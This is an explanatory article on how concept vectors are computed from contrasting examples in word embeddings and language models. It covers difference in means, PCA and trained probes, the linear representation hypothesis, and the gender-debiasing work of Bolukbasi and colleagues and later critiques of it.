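# Concept vectors from contrasting examples: difference in means, word-embedding debiasing and representation engineering

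## What is a concept vector?

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that stands for one property, such as gender, honesty or positive sentiment. Researchers find it by comparing the network's numbers on examples that have the property with its numbers on examples that lack it. They can then use the vector to measure how strongly a new input has the property, or shift the network's numbers along the vector to try to change its behaviour. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used such a direction to measure and remove gender bias in word embeddings. In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied the idea to large language models under the name representation engineering.

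### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector), often a few hundred long, that a computer learns for a word from a large body of text. In skip-gram, one of two methods that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, a simple model uses each word in a text to predict the words within about ten places of it. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the predictions. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. Country names, for instance, tend to form a cluster, as *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) describes.

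The differences between word vectors turned out to carry meaning too. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got a vector very close to the one for "queen". So the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The difference woman − man is a simple concept vector made from a single pair of words.

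To test how general this is, Mikolov and colleagues wrote nearly 20,000 analogy questions. For "big is to biggest as small is to what?", their program computes biggest − big + small and finds the word whose vector points most nearly the same way. Skip-gram vectors with 640 numbers per word gave exactly the right word for 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. The search excludes the question's own words, so if "king" is the nearest word to king − man + woman, the program returns the next nearest. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argued in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the way researchers implemented and used analogies may have distorted the picture of bias in embeddings.

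Results also depend on which analogy questions are used. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another widely used set of embeddings, reached 75% on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. The regularity is real but inconsistent, and the king and queen example makes it look more reliable than it is.

### From tokens to activations

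A word embedding gives "bank" the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each, much like a word embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one token. After a few layers, the activation for "bank" depends on the words that came before it.

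Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the activation instead of overwriting it. With a rescaling step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

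new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer reads the running activation h, called the residual stream, and adds to it, so at any depth h equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This account comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final activation with that token's output vector, called its unembedding, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

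This additive design makes concept vectors convenient in transformers. A researcher who adds a vector to the residual stream at a middle layer changes the input to every later layer. The design also explains why people look for directions rather than individual numbers. As Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so a concept can lie along any direction, spread over every number in the list.

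### Three things to do with a direction

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose a model's activation at the word "fine" in a film review is h = (2, 1), and a researcher already has the vector v = (3, 4) for positive sentiment.

The *length* of v = (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing v by its length gives u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same *direction* as v. The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so for h = (2, 1), h · v = 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. The *cosine* divides the dot product by both lengths, which here gives 10 / (√5 × 5) ≈ 0.89. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The *projection* of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v. It equals (h · u)u = 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder of h, (0.8,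 −0.6), is at right angles to v.

The three uses of a concept vector follow directly.

- **Reading** scores an activation by its dot product with the vector. Using u, the word "fine" scores 2. An activation of (3, 4) would score 5 and one of (4, −3) would score 0.
- **Steering** adds a scaled copy of the vector while the model runs. Adding 5u turns (2, 1) into (5, 5), which scores 7. The later layers now compute from (5, 5), and if they respond to sentiment along this direction, the model should write something more cheerful.
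- **Projecting out** subtracts the component along the vector. The activation becomes (0.8, −0.6) and scores 0. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, give the general formula: h − (h · v / |v|²) v.

This arithmetic works for any vector, including a random one. Projecting out v always brings the score along v to zero, but only an experiment can show whether the model still represents sentiment.

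### The linear representation hypothesis

The experiment would work if networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Bartoszcze and colleagues say that representation engineering depends on this assumption, because if concepts were entangled non-linearly, changing one might unpredictably alter others.

The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, and it is probably false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples from several models, including the days of the week, which two language models arrange in a circle. The weak version covers only some concepts. Plenty of evidence supports it, but it is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the concepts it covers. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

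The answer can also depend on how a researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe (a classifier that uses a weighted sum of an activation's numbers) distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probe instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's.

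The linear representation hypothesis is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for concept vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had already distinguished three claims in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that the differences within matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all point the same way. The second is that one can read the concept from an activation with a dot product. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

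Park and colleagues proved that these claims are indirectly connected. A direction shared by word pairs among the *unembeddings* works for reading a concept, because the log-odds that the model picks "queen" over "king" rise linearly with the dot product between that direction and the final activation. Steering needs a direction among the *activations* that shifts the target concept without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. The two directions are not necessarily the same vector.

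Park and colleagues also found a reason to distrust ordinary angles. The model's predictions depend only on dot products between activations and unembeddings. If we double the first number in every unembedding and halve the first number in every final activation, every prediction stays the same. But two unembedding directions that were at right angles, say (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3. Training gives no reason to prefer one version to the other. They therefore propose a different inner product (a corrected dot product) that accounts for how the unembeddings vary across the vocabulary. Under it, the reading vector and the steering vector for a concept coincide.

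They tested this on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences within word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A French-to-Spanish direction computed from single words distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while a male-to-female direction could not. When they added the male-to-female vector to the final activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". When they added the largest multiple of the vector, "king" dropped out of the five most likely next words.

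That is good evidence that reading and steering can go together, but the proofs apply only to the network's last layer. Lee and colleagues note that in most experiments, both reading and steering work better in the middle layers, which no comparable theory covers.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, show why the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the one along which the model stores it. Their example uses two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose storage directions are not at right angles. The same thing can happen in the film review. If the model stores sentiment along (0.6, 0.8) and formality along (1, 0), the activation (2, 1) contains 1.25 units of each. Reading sentiment along (0.6, 0.8) gives 2, which is too high because 0.75 of that score comes from formality. Reading it along (0,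 1.25) gives the correct score of 1.25 because that vector is at right angles to formality.

So (0, 1.25) is better for detecting sentiment but worse for steering. Adding (0, 1) to the activation raises sentiment by 1.25 units and lowers formality by 0.75, while adding a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) changes only sentiment. A researcher who picks a vector because it detects sentiment accurately may therefore cause a side effect when steering with it that the accuracy score does not measure.

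A network needs more dimensions if the concepts it stores linearly must also be read linearly. Suppose that a layer has to store a very large number of possible concepts, of which at most *k* are present in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, the number of dimensions required grows roughly in proportion to *k*. Garg and colleagues prove that if the concepts must be read with a plain dot product, it grows roughly with *k*².

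Even if a probe detects a concept without error, the model may not use the direction the probe found. Park and colleagues give the example of a training set in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French could pick up on maleness, and it would score well for as long as the correlation lasted, whether or not the model uses that direction to choose a French word. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often conflate: that a concept is linearly decodable from an activation, and that later computation relies on it there. Probing can establish the first, but the second requires an intervention, in which someone changes the activation and checks whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

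## How is a concept vector computed from contrasting examples?

The simplest method is to average the activations for examples with the property, do the same for examples without it, and subtract the second average from the first. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies the method to a network that generates particle-physics data, calls it the most common way to build a steering vector in language models. Most of what can go wrong comes from the choices made around the subtraction, including which examples to use.

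### Writing the contrast set

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for positive sentiment in film reviews. One matched pair of sentences could be "The acting was superb" and "The acting was dreadful." Another could be "The plot was superb" and "The plot was dreadful." Only the sentiment is meant to differ within each pair.

When the concept is a chatbot's trait, researchers often have the model write the examples. In *Persona Matters* (2026), a model answers 20 questions twice, once under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that encourages the trait and once under one that elicits its opposite. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a similar method for 53 traits, with 40 prompts for each.

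Models don't always follow the prompt, so some researchers filter the results. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a filter for an altruism vector in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the altruism of each response from 0 to 100. A pair stays in the set only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50. This removes pairs in which the model didn't follow its instructions, but it would still keep a pair with nearly equal scores, such as 51 and 49.

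Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) report in *Representation Engineering* that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough to compute a concept vector, depending on the task.

### Choosing a token and a layer

A 100-token response passing through 30 layers produces 3,000 activations, but the method needs only one per example. A common choice is the activation at the last token, because a model that processes text from left to right has processed all of it only at that point. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements using the activation at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

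Zou and colleagues also use the last token by default, in their case the last token of a prompt that asks the model about the concept. Their alternative is the token for the concept's name. They compared the two on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, using a test of how much happiness different scenarios bring. The last token gave 79.2% accuracy on ordinary prompts but only 67.8% when the prompt contained a user's misleading opinion. At the word "happiness", accuracy fell less, from 76.5% to 74.6%. But on science questions with the 70B model, accuracy fell more at the last piece of the word "truthfulness" than at the last token of the prompt.

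A trait such as altruism can show up anywhere in a response, so *Persona Vectors in Games* and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* average the activations over all the response's tokens. *Persona Matters* does the same in its reported experiments, although its code also averages over the prompt's tokens and computes a version from the prompt's last token.

Researchers choose the layer either by a rule fixed in advance or by trying several. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model for every trait, and *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tried different layers of a 7B Llama chat model and found that steering improved up to the middle layers, around layer 13, and then got worse. They also compared four places within a layer, and the residual stream usually worked best.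 In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the accuracy of probes for true and false statements also peaks in the middle layers.

Anyone who tries several layers has to choose the best one using different examples from those in the final test, because choosing it on the test itself can inflate the reported accuracy. Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness vector in LLaMA-2-Chat 13B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one set of examples, the layer they had chosen beforehand gave 54.2% accuracy, while the layer that scored best on the test gave 64.2%.

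### Averaging and subtracting

Write h for the activation at the chosen token and layer, and μ₊ and μ₋ for the average activations of the positive and negative groups. The concept vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose the four film sentences give these two-number activations:

| Sentence | Superb | Dreadful | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The acting was … | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| The plot was … | (6, 5) | (1, 6) | (5, −1) |
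| Average | (5, 3) | (1, 3) | (4, 0) |

The averages of the two groups differ by (4, 0), and the average of the two differences is also (4, 0). This always happens with paired examples, because the order of adding and subtracting makes no difference:

(1/n) Σ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ) = (1/n) Σ h₊ᵢ − (1/n) Σ h₋ᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that pairs are appealing because the subtraction cancels whatever their members share. But the average difference doesn't depend on how the sentences are paired. If we match "The acting was superb" with "The plot was dreadful", and the positive sentence about the plot with the negative one about the acting, the differences become (3, −5) and (5, 5), and their average is still (4, 0). The topic cancels in the average because both groups contain one sentence about acting and one about the plot.

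If the positive group contained only the plot sentence and the negative group only the acting sentence, the vector would be (6, 5) − (1, 0) = (5, 5). It would mix sentiment with topic, and the mistake would not be visible in the arithmetic. This is a good reason to drop both members of a pair when one fails a filter.

An average can also hide disagreement among the examples. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* points out that individual pairs can respond strongly in opposite directions and cancel in the mean. If half the pairs differ by 9 along some direction and the other half by −7, the average is 1, although no pair has a difference close to 1. The separate differences are therefore worth examining before anyone relies on their mean.

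### Setting the sign and scale, and testing the result

The difference in means already has a sign, because the researcher subtracts the negative group's average from the positive group's. It also has a natural length, because adding it to the average negative activation gives the average positive one. For example, adding (4, 0) to (1, 3) gives (5, 3).

When a concept vector is used for reading, its length doesn't matter, but the scores need a zero point. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) subtracts the average training activation before projecting onto the unit vector. In the film example, the overall average is (3, 3) and the unit vector is (1, 0), so a new review with activation (4, 9) scores 1, slightly on the positive side.

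To steer a model, the researcher must also choose how much of the vector to add. Im and Li tried six multiples between 0.5 and 3 and chose among them using validation examples. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that this search takes a lot of computation, because it requires hundreds of generated responses for each vector and the best multiple differs from one vector to the next.

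The last step is to test the vector on examples that weren't used to compute it, which is essential in high dimensions. If each activation were pure noise, made up of 4,000 independent numbers of equal variance, and a researcher randomly assigned 20 examples to each group, the difference in means would still separate the two groups by about 20 standard deviations, because each example contributes to its own group's mean. On new examples, the vector would do no better than chance. The effect is smaller in real activations because their numbers are correlated, but a high score on the original contrast set is still weak evidence that the vector captures the concept.

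Marks and Tegmark computed their vectors on 80% of a dataset and tested them on the other 20%. In a harder test, the new statements were about a different subject. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. That is much better evidence for a general truth direction than success on more number comparisons would be.

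### Principal component analysis

Some methods replace the average with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction is called the first principal component. Applied to paired differences, PCA can fail in a surprising way. Take four differences:

(2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0)

Every pair agrees that the concept adds 2 to the first number, and the mean is (2, 0). But ordinary PCA begins by subtracting the mean, which leaves

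(0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 0)

The only variation left is in the second number, so PCA returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the concept. This happens because PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, and the concept is the part that is the same in every difference. If all four differences were exactly (2, 0), nothing would vary and PCA could not identify a direction.

One way to avoid this is to flip the sign of every other difference:

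(2, 0), (−2, −1), (2, −1), (−2, 0)

The mean is now (0, −0.5). Subtracting it leaves large variation in the first number and little in the second, so PCA returns (1, 0). Zou and colleagues' formula for behaviours such as honesty includes this alternating sign. They don't explain the sign, but without it their method would have the problem above. For concepts, they pair examples at random. This has a similar effect because the example with more of the concept sometimes comes first and sometimes second.

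*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* gives a different formula that also avoids the problem. It uses several pairs of words because a single pair is noisy. For example, "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. The method subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two members. A pair whose difference is (2, 1) contributes (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so every difference appears with both signs and the overall mean is zero. In the example, PCA again returns (1, 0). *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers this version as "center PCA", along with "diff PCA", which applies PCA to the differences directly.

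Im and Li found that PCA did much worse than the difference in means. When they steered the Llama model towards refusing requests on multiple-choice questions, the difference in means gave 90% accuracy and PCA of differences gave 64%. For another behaviour, they plotted the activations and saw that the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector. But the formula they give for RepE leaves out the sign flips, so their result is good evidence against ordinary PCA of differences but weaker evidence against the method that Zou and colleagues described.

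Even with the flips, PCA can return the wrong direction if something else varies more than the concept does. If the four differences were (2, 0), (2, 5), (2, −5) and (2, 0), the mean would still be (2, 0), but PCA would return (0, 1) with either correction. Zou and colleagues report a similar problem in practice. With only a few examples, a small fraction of their runs had much lower accuracy than average, which they attribute to the first principal component capturing superficial features of the sample.

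### Where an unsupervised method still needs labels

PCA is attractive because it can work without labels. Zou and colleagues often pair unlabelled examples at random, and they call the procedure unsupervised. To compute a difference in means, however, a researcher has to know which group each example belongs to.

PCA doesn't determine the sign of the direction it finds. If (1, 0) is a solution, so is (−1, 0), and a truthfulness vector with the wrong sign points toward falsehood. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by projecting labelled positive and negative examples onto the vector and reversing it if the negatives score higher. Zou and colleagues also use labels to choose the sign, and to choose the layer. In one TruthfulQA experiment, they used 25 labelled questions from another test for both.

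Representation engineering's method for behaviours uses prompts as a less obvious kind of label. To find an honesty direction, the researcher runs the model under one prompt that calls for honesty and another that doesn't. Nobody marks the individual responses, but the prompt already determines which group each one belongs to. Choosing a steering multiple and measuring accuracy also take some judgement of which outputs show the behaviour. "Unsupervised" here means that the direction comes from unlabelled activations, but a usable concept vector still needs at least a few labels.

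### Comparison with a trained classifier

A linear probe needs labels too, but it finds its direction by training. The usual choice is logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights until the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible, and the list of weights is the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can find a direction that separates the groups better than the difference in means does, because it uses all the training activations rather than only the two group averages.

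The improvement can come from something unrelated to the concept. Suppose the group averages differ by (1, 0), so the second number has the same average in both groups. Within each group, both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Noise that raises the first number usually raises the second too, so subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes much of the noise from the first. The best linear classifier does this subtraction, so it points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the mean difference.

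Along (1, 0), the group averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, which gives a separation of 1.00 standard deviations. Along (1, −0.8), the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance is only

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The standard deviation is therefore 0.6 and the separation is 1/0.6 = 1.67. If the noise follows a bell curve and the groups are equally large, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

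So the classifier is better at telling the groups apart, but its weight of −0.8 doesn't mean the concept lowers the second number. Steering along (1, −0.8) would still lower that number, with the same risk of side effects as in the earlier example of sentiment and formality.

Brain-imaging researchers had already met this problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) discusses when such methods allow conclusions about the brain. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes how a classifier can put weight on sources in the brain that have no relevant signal, just to cancel correlated noise. The standard correction, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* also uses, multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the numbers vary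 together. In the example, Σ has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so

Σw = (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0)

This points along (1, 0), the direction of the difference in means.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that structured noise largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. When the noise is the same in every direction, the weights line up with the signal. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) illustrates this with simulated activations whose true concept direction is (1, 0). As the noise rotates, the classifier's direction moves away from the concept direction. A "pattern" vector stays aligned with it, because it is computed by predicting the activations from the labels instead of the labels from the activations. With two labels, the pattern vector has the same direction as the difference in means, though its length may differ. *Post-Hoc Concept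 Disentanglement* (2025) also argues for pattern vectors because they are more robust to noise and unaffected by rescaling the features.

The classifier's advantage also depends on the noise staying the same. If the two numbers were uncorrelated in new texts, the variance along (1, −0.8) would be 1.64 and the separation would fall to 0.78, below the 1.00 of the plain difference in means. Marks and Tegmark therefore use two versions of their probe. For test examples from the same dataset, they multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936. For other datasets, they use the plain mean difference.

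The difference in means is usually only slightly less accurate than a trained classifier. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that logistic regression and another trained linear classifier were the most accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones, while the difference in means did reasonably well. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means generalised worse than trained probes in LLaMA-2 7B but about as well in the 13B and 70B models.

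The bigger difference appeared when they used the vectors to change the model's answers. They computed both vectors from statements about cities and added them while the 13B model judged false statements about Spanish words. The difference in means moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements, and the logistic regression vector moved them 13% of the way. In the 70B model, though, the figures were 58% and 55%, so this advantage may not carry over to larger models.

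The two methods are also related. Im and Li show that if logistic regression starts with all its weights at or near zero, its first training step points close to the difference in means, and later steps can move away from it. The final direction therefore depends on how long training lasts, as well as on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting the training set too closely. *Navigating Neural Space* reports that when data are scarce, classifier-based vectors are sensitive to the strength of this penalty and to the random seed. A paper that compares "the probe direction" with the difference in means therefore tests only one choice of these settings.

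Vector length also complicates the comparison. In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, the difference in means steered better than the classifier vector on all seven behaviours. But in the case they plotted, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, and the classifier vector was much shorter. They scaled the vectors by at most 3, so some of the gap could come from adding too little of the classifier vector. When the model wrote free-form answers, the difference in means did better on four behaviours and the classifier vector on three.

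Both methods choose a vector from the model's activations, without checking how adding it changes the model's output. A researcher can instead train the vector, adjusting it until adding it makes the model write the desired text. Bao and colleagues say that vectors trained this way are often more effective than the difference in means, though they require an optimisation that averaging doesn't.

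## How was a gender direction used against bias in word embeddings, and did it work?

One of the first practical uses of a concept vector was to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that software built on embeddings would amplify the stereotypes in their training text. In their example, a search for computer science PhD students finds two web pages that differ only in the student's name, John or Mary. If computing terms lie closer to male names in the embedding, the search engine may rank John's page higher. To prevent this, they projected a gender direction out of the vector for every word that should be gender-neutral.

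Schmidt had published a simpler version of the idea a year earlier, in *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015). He trained vectors of 500 numbers on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, then projected two directions, he − she and man − woman, out of every word's vector. Before the change, the words nearest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards the nearest was "he", and "guy" rose from 1,826th place to about sixth. Schmidt wanted to study language rather than repair software. He could use the genderless space to match words and list the terms that students use for men and women in otherwise similar contexts, such as "genius" and "goddess".

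Projecting out directions one after another can bring back part of one already removed if the directions aren't at right angles. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the word vector (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). Removing (0.6, 0.8) from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along (1, 0) again. Schmidt's code removes directions one after another, so some of he − she can return when it removes man − woman.

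### Finding and measuring the bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues started with a public word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. They kept only the short lower-case entries among the 50,000 most frequent, which left 26,377. They then rescaled every vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two word vectors equals their cosine similarity.

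Bolukbasi et al. (2016) found the gender direction using ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They subtracted each pair's midpoint from its two word vectors, then applied PCA to the results. The top component, which they called g, explained most of the variation, far more than the top component of ten random vectors would.

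Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether the gender direction matches what people regard as stereotypes by ranking occupations along she − he. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. The ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with ratings from US crowd workers, ten of whom judged how stereotypically male or female each job was. Its correlation with the ranking from a GloVe embedding of web pages was 0.81, so the pattern wasn't limited to Google News. Counting words would not have given the same result, because "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find surprising, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she".

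Their measure of *direct bias* is the average overlap between g and the words in a neutral set N:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap counts as 1, and at c = 1 the measure is the plain average of the absolute cosines. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the result was 0.08. A random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with g, so the order of the occupations is better evidence of bias than the average is.

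Two neutral words can also be close to each other because both have female associations. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues call this *indirect bias* and measure how much of a similarity disappears without g:

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

Here w⊥ is w with its component along g removed. Suppose g = (1, 0, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The similarity of w and v is 0.744. Setting the first number of w and v to zero removes their components along g, and rescaling the results to length 1 gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose similarity is 0.6. The similarity fell by 0.144, so β is 0.144/0.744, or 19%. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. For "pitcher" and "softball", which have an obvious connection, it was −1%.

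### Removing the direction

The method first needs a list of words that should keep their gender, such as "sister" and "businesswoman". The researchers picked 218 from dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier that extended the list to 6,449 words across the full vocabulary. They treated all other words as neutral and admitted that deciding which words belong on the list is partly subjective. Hard debiasing then has two steps.

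The **neutralise** step subtracts from each gender-neutral word's vector its component along the gender direction g, then rescales the vector to length 1. With g = (1, 0), the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) and then (0, 1).

**Equalise.** Make the two members of each gendered pair differ only along g, by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose "male" is (0.2, 0.98) and "female" is (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.4, 0.89), and both words take its second number, 0.89. To have length 1, each then needs a first number of size √(1 − 0.89²) = 0.456. "Male" was below the average along g and "female" above it, so they become

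male = (−0.456, 0.89)

female = (0.456, 0.89)

The neutral word (0, 1) now has a dot product of 0.89 with both "male" and "female". The method has to set each word's sign by comparing it with the average, because both words started on the female side of zero, as they did in the real embedding. If it had kept the original signs, the two words would have ended up with the same vector.

Equalising also removes differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. A company can "grandfather" a regulation but can't "grandmother" one, and a language model might need that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a soft variant, which looks for a single linear transformation T of the whole embedding that minimises

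‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

W holds all the word vectors and N holds the gender-neutral ones. The first term penalises changes to the similarities between words, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises overlap between the neutral words and the gender direction g. The paper used λ = 0.2. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising.

### The reported results

The test used a program that searched for pairs of words x and y whose difference points the same way as she − he. The program scored each pair by cos(she − he, x − y) and discarded pairs whose vectors were more than 1 apart. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. Before debiasing, at least half the workers called 29 of the pairs (19%) stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debiasing, the figure was 6%, and sensible pairs such as ovarian cancer–prostate cancer remained. The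 soft variant removed fewer stereotypes. On three standard tests of word similarity and analogies, no score changed by more than 0.4 points.

The algebra nearly guarantees the fall from 19% to 6%, so the fall is not independent confirmation that the method worked. Neutral words have no component along g, so the difference between any two of them is at right angles to g. If "she" and "he" are one of the equalised pairs, she − he points exactly along g. Any pair of neutral words then scores 0, and the search returns only pairs with positive scores. Sewing–carpentry therefore cannot appear in the new list, however strongly the embedding still associates sewing with women. Each remaining stereotyped pair must include a word that the method left gendered.

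Direct bias and β share a weakness. Both measure only what lies along g, so both fall to zero for every neutralised word. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias, and reported an example instead. After debiasing, "receptionist" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football axis, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" entered. "Bookkeeper" stayed but fell from second to fourth.

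### What analogies can show

The analogy in the paper's title depends on a rule in the standard search, which excludes the question's own words. The search therefore can't complete "man is to doctor as woman is to…" with "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow such answers, the answer for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer", and the answer for "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

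This doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. When the standard search is allowed to return words from the question, it usually does so whatever the topic, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on ordinary analogies falls from 74% to 21%. Neither version of the search is much evidence about gender bias in "doctor", because the restricted one can't return the unbiased answer and the unrestricted one tends to return it whether or not the embedding is biased.

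The search by pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues designed depends less on which question a researcher asks, but its results also depend on the vocabulary size and a distance limit. Nissim and colleagues varied both when they used the search to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to…". With the original vocabulary of 50,000 words, the answer was "doctors" at a limit of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9 and "midwife" at the original limit of 1. When they doubled the vocabulary, the answer was "gynecologist" at every limit they listed between 0.8 and 1.2. That word is the 51,839th most frequent, so the original vocabulary had excluded it.

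Nissim and colleagues also found a case of researchers seeing what they expected. The first version of a 2019 paper on racial bias reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but the researchers had accidentally run the query backwards. The actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they object that anyone who looks through a list of answers for an offensive one will probably find it.

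### Recovering the bias

A better test would look for gender in the debiased vectors without using g. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran several such tests on the hard-debiased Google News embedding. They left out words that are gendered by definition and labeled each remaining word male or female by its position along he − she in the *original* embedding. Then they checked whether they could still recover the labels from the debiased vectors.

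First they used the k-means algorithm to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters, without using the labels. Next they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also counted the male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbours and compared the count with the profession's original bias.

| Test | Original embedding | After hard debiasing |
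| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a profession's bias and its male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. The researchers found similar results for a 2018 variant of GloVe whose designers had tried to confine gender to one number in each word's vector during training. The classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy on that variant.

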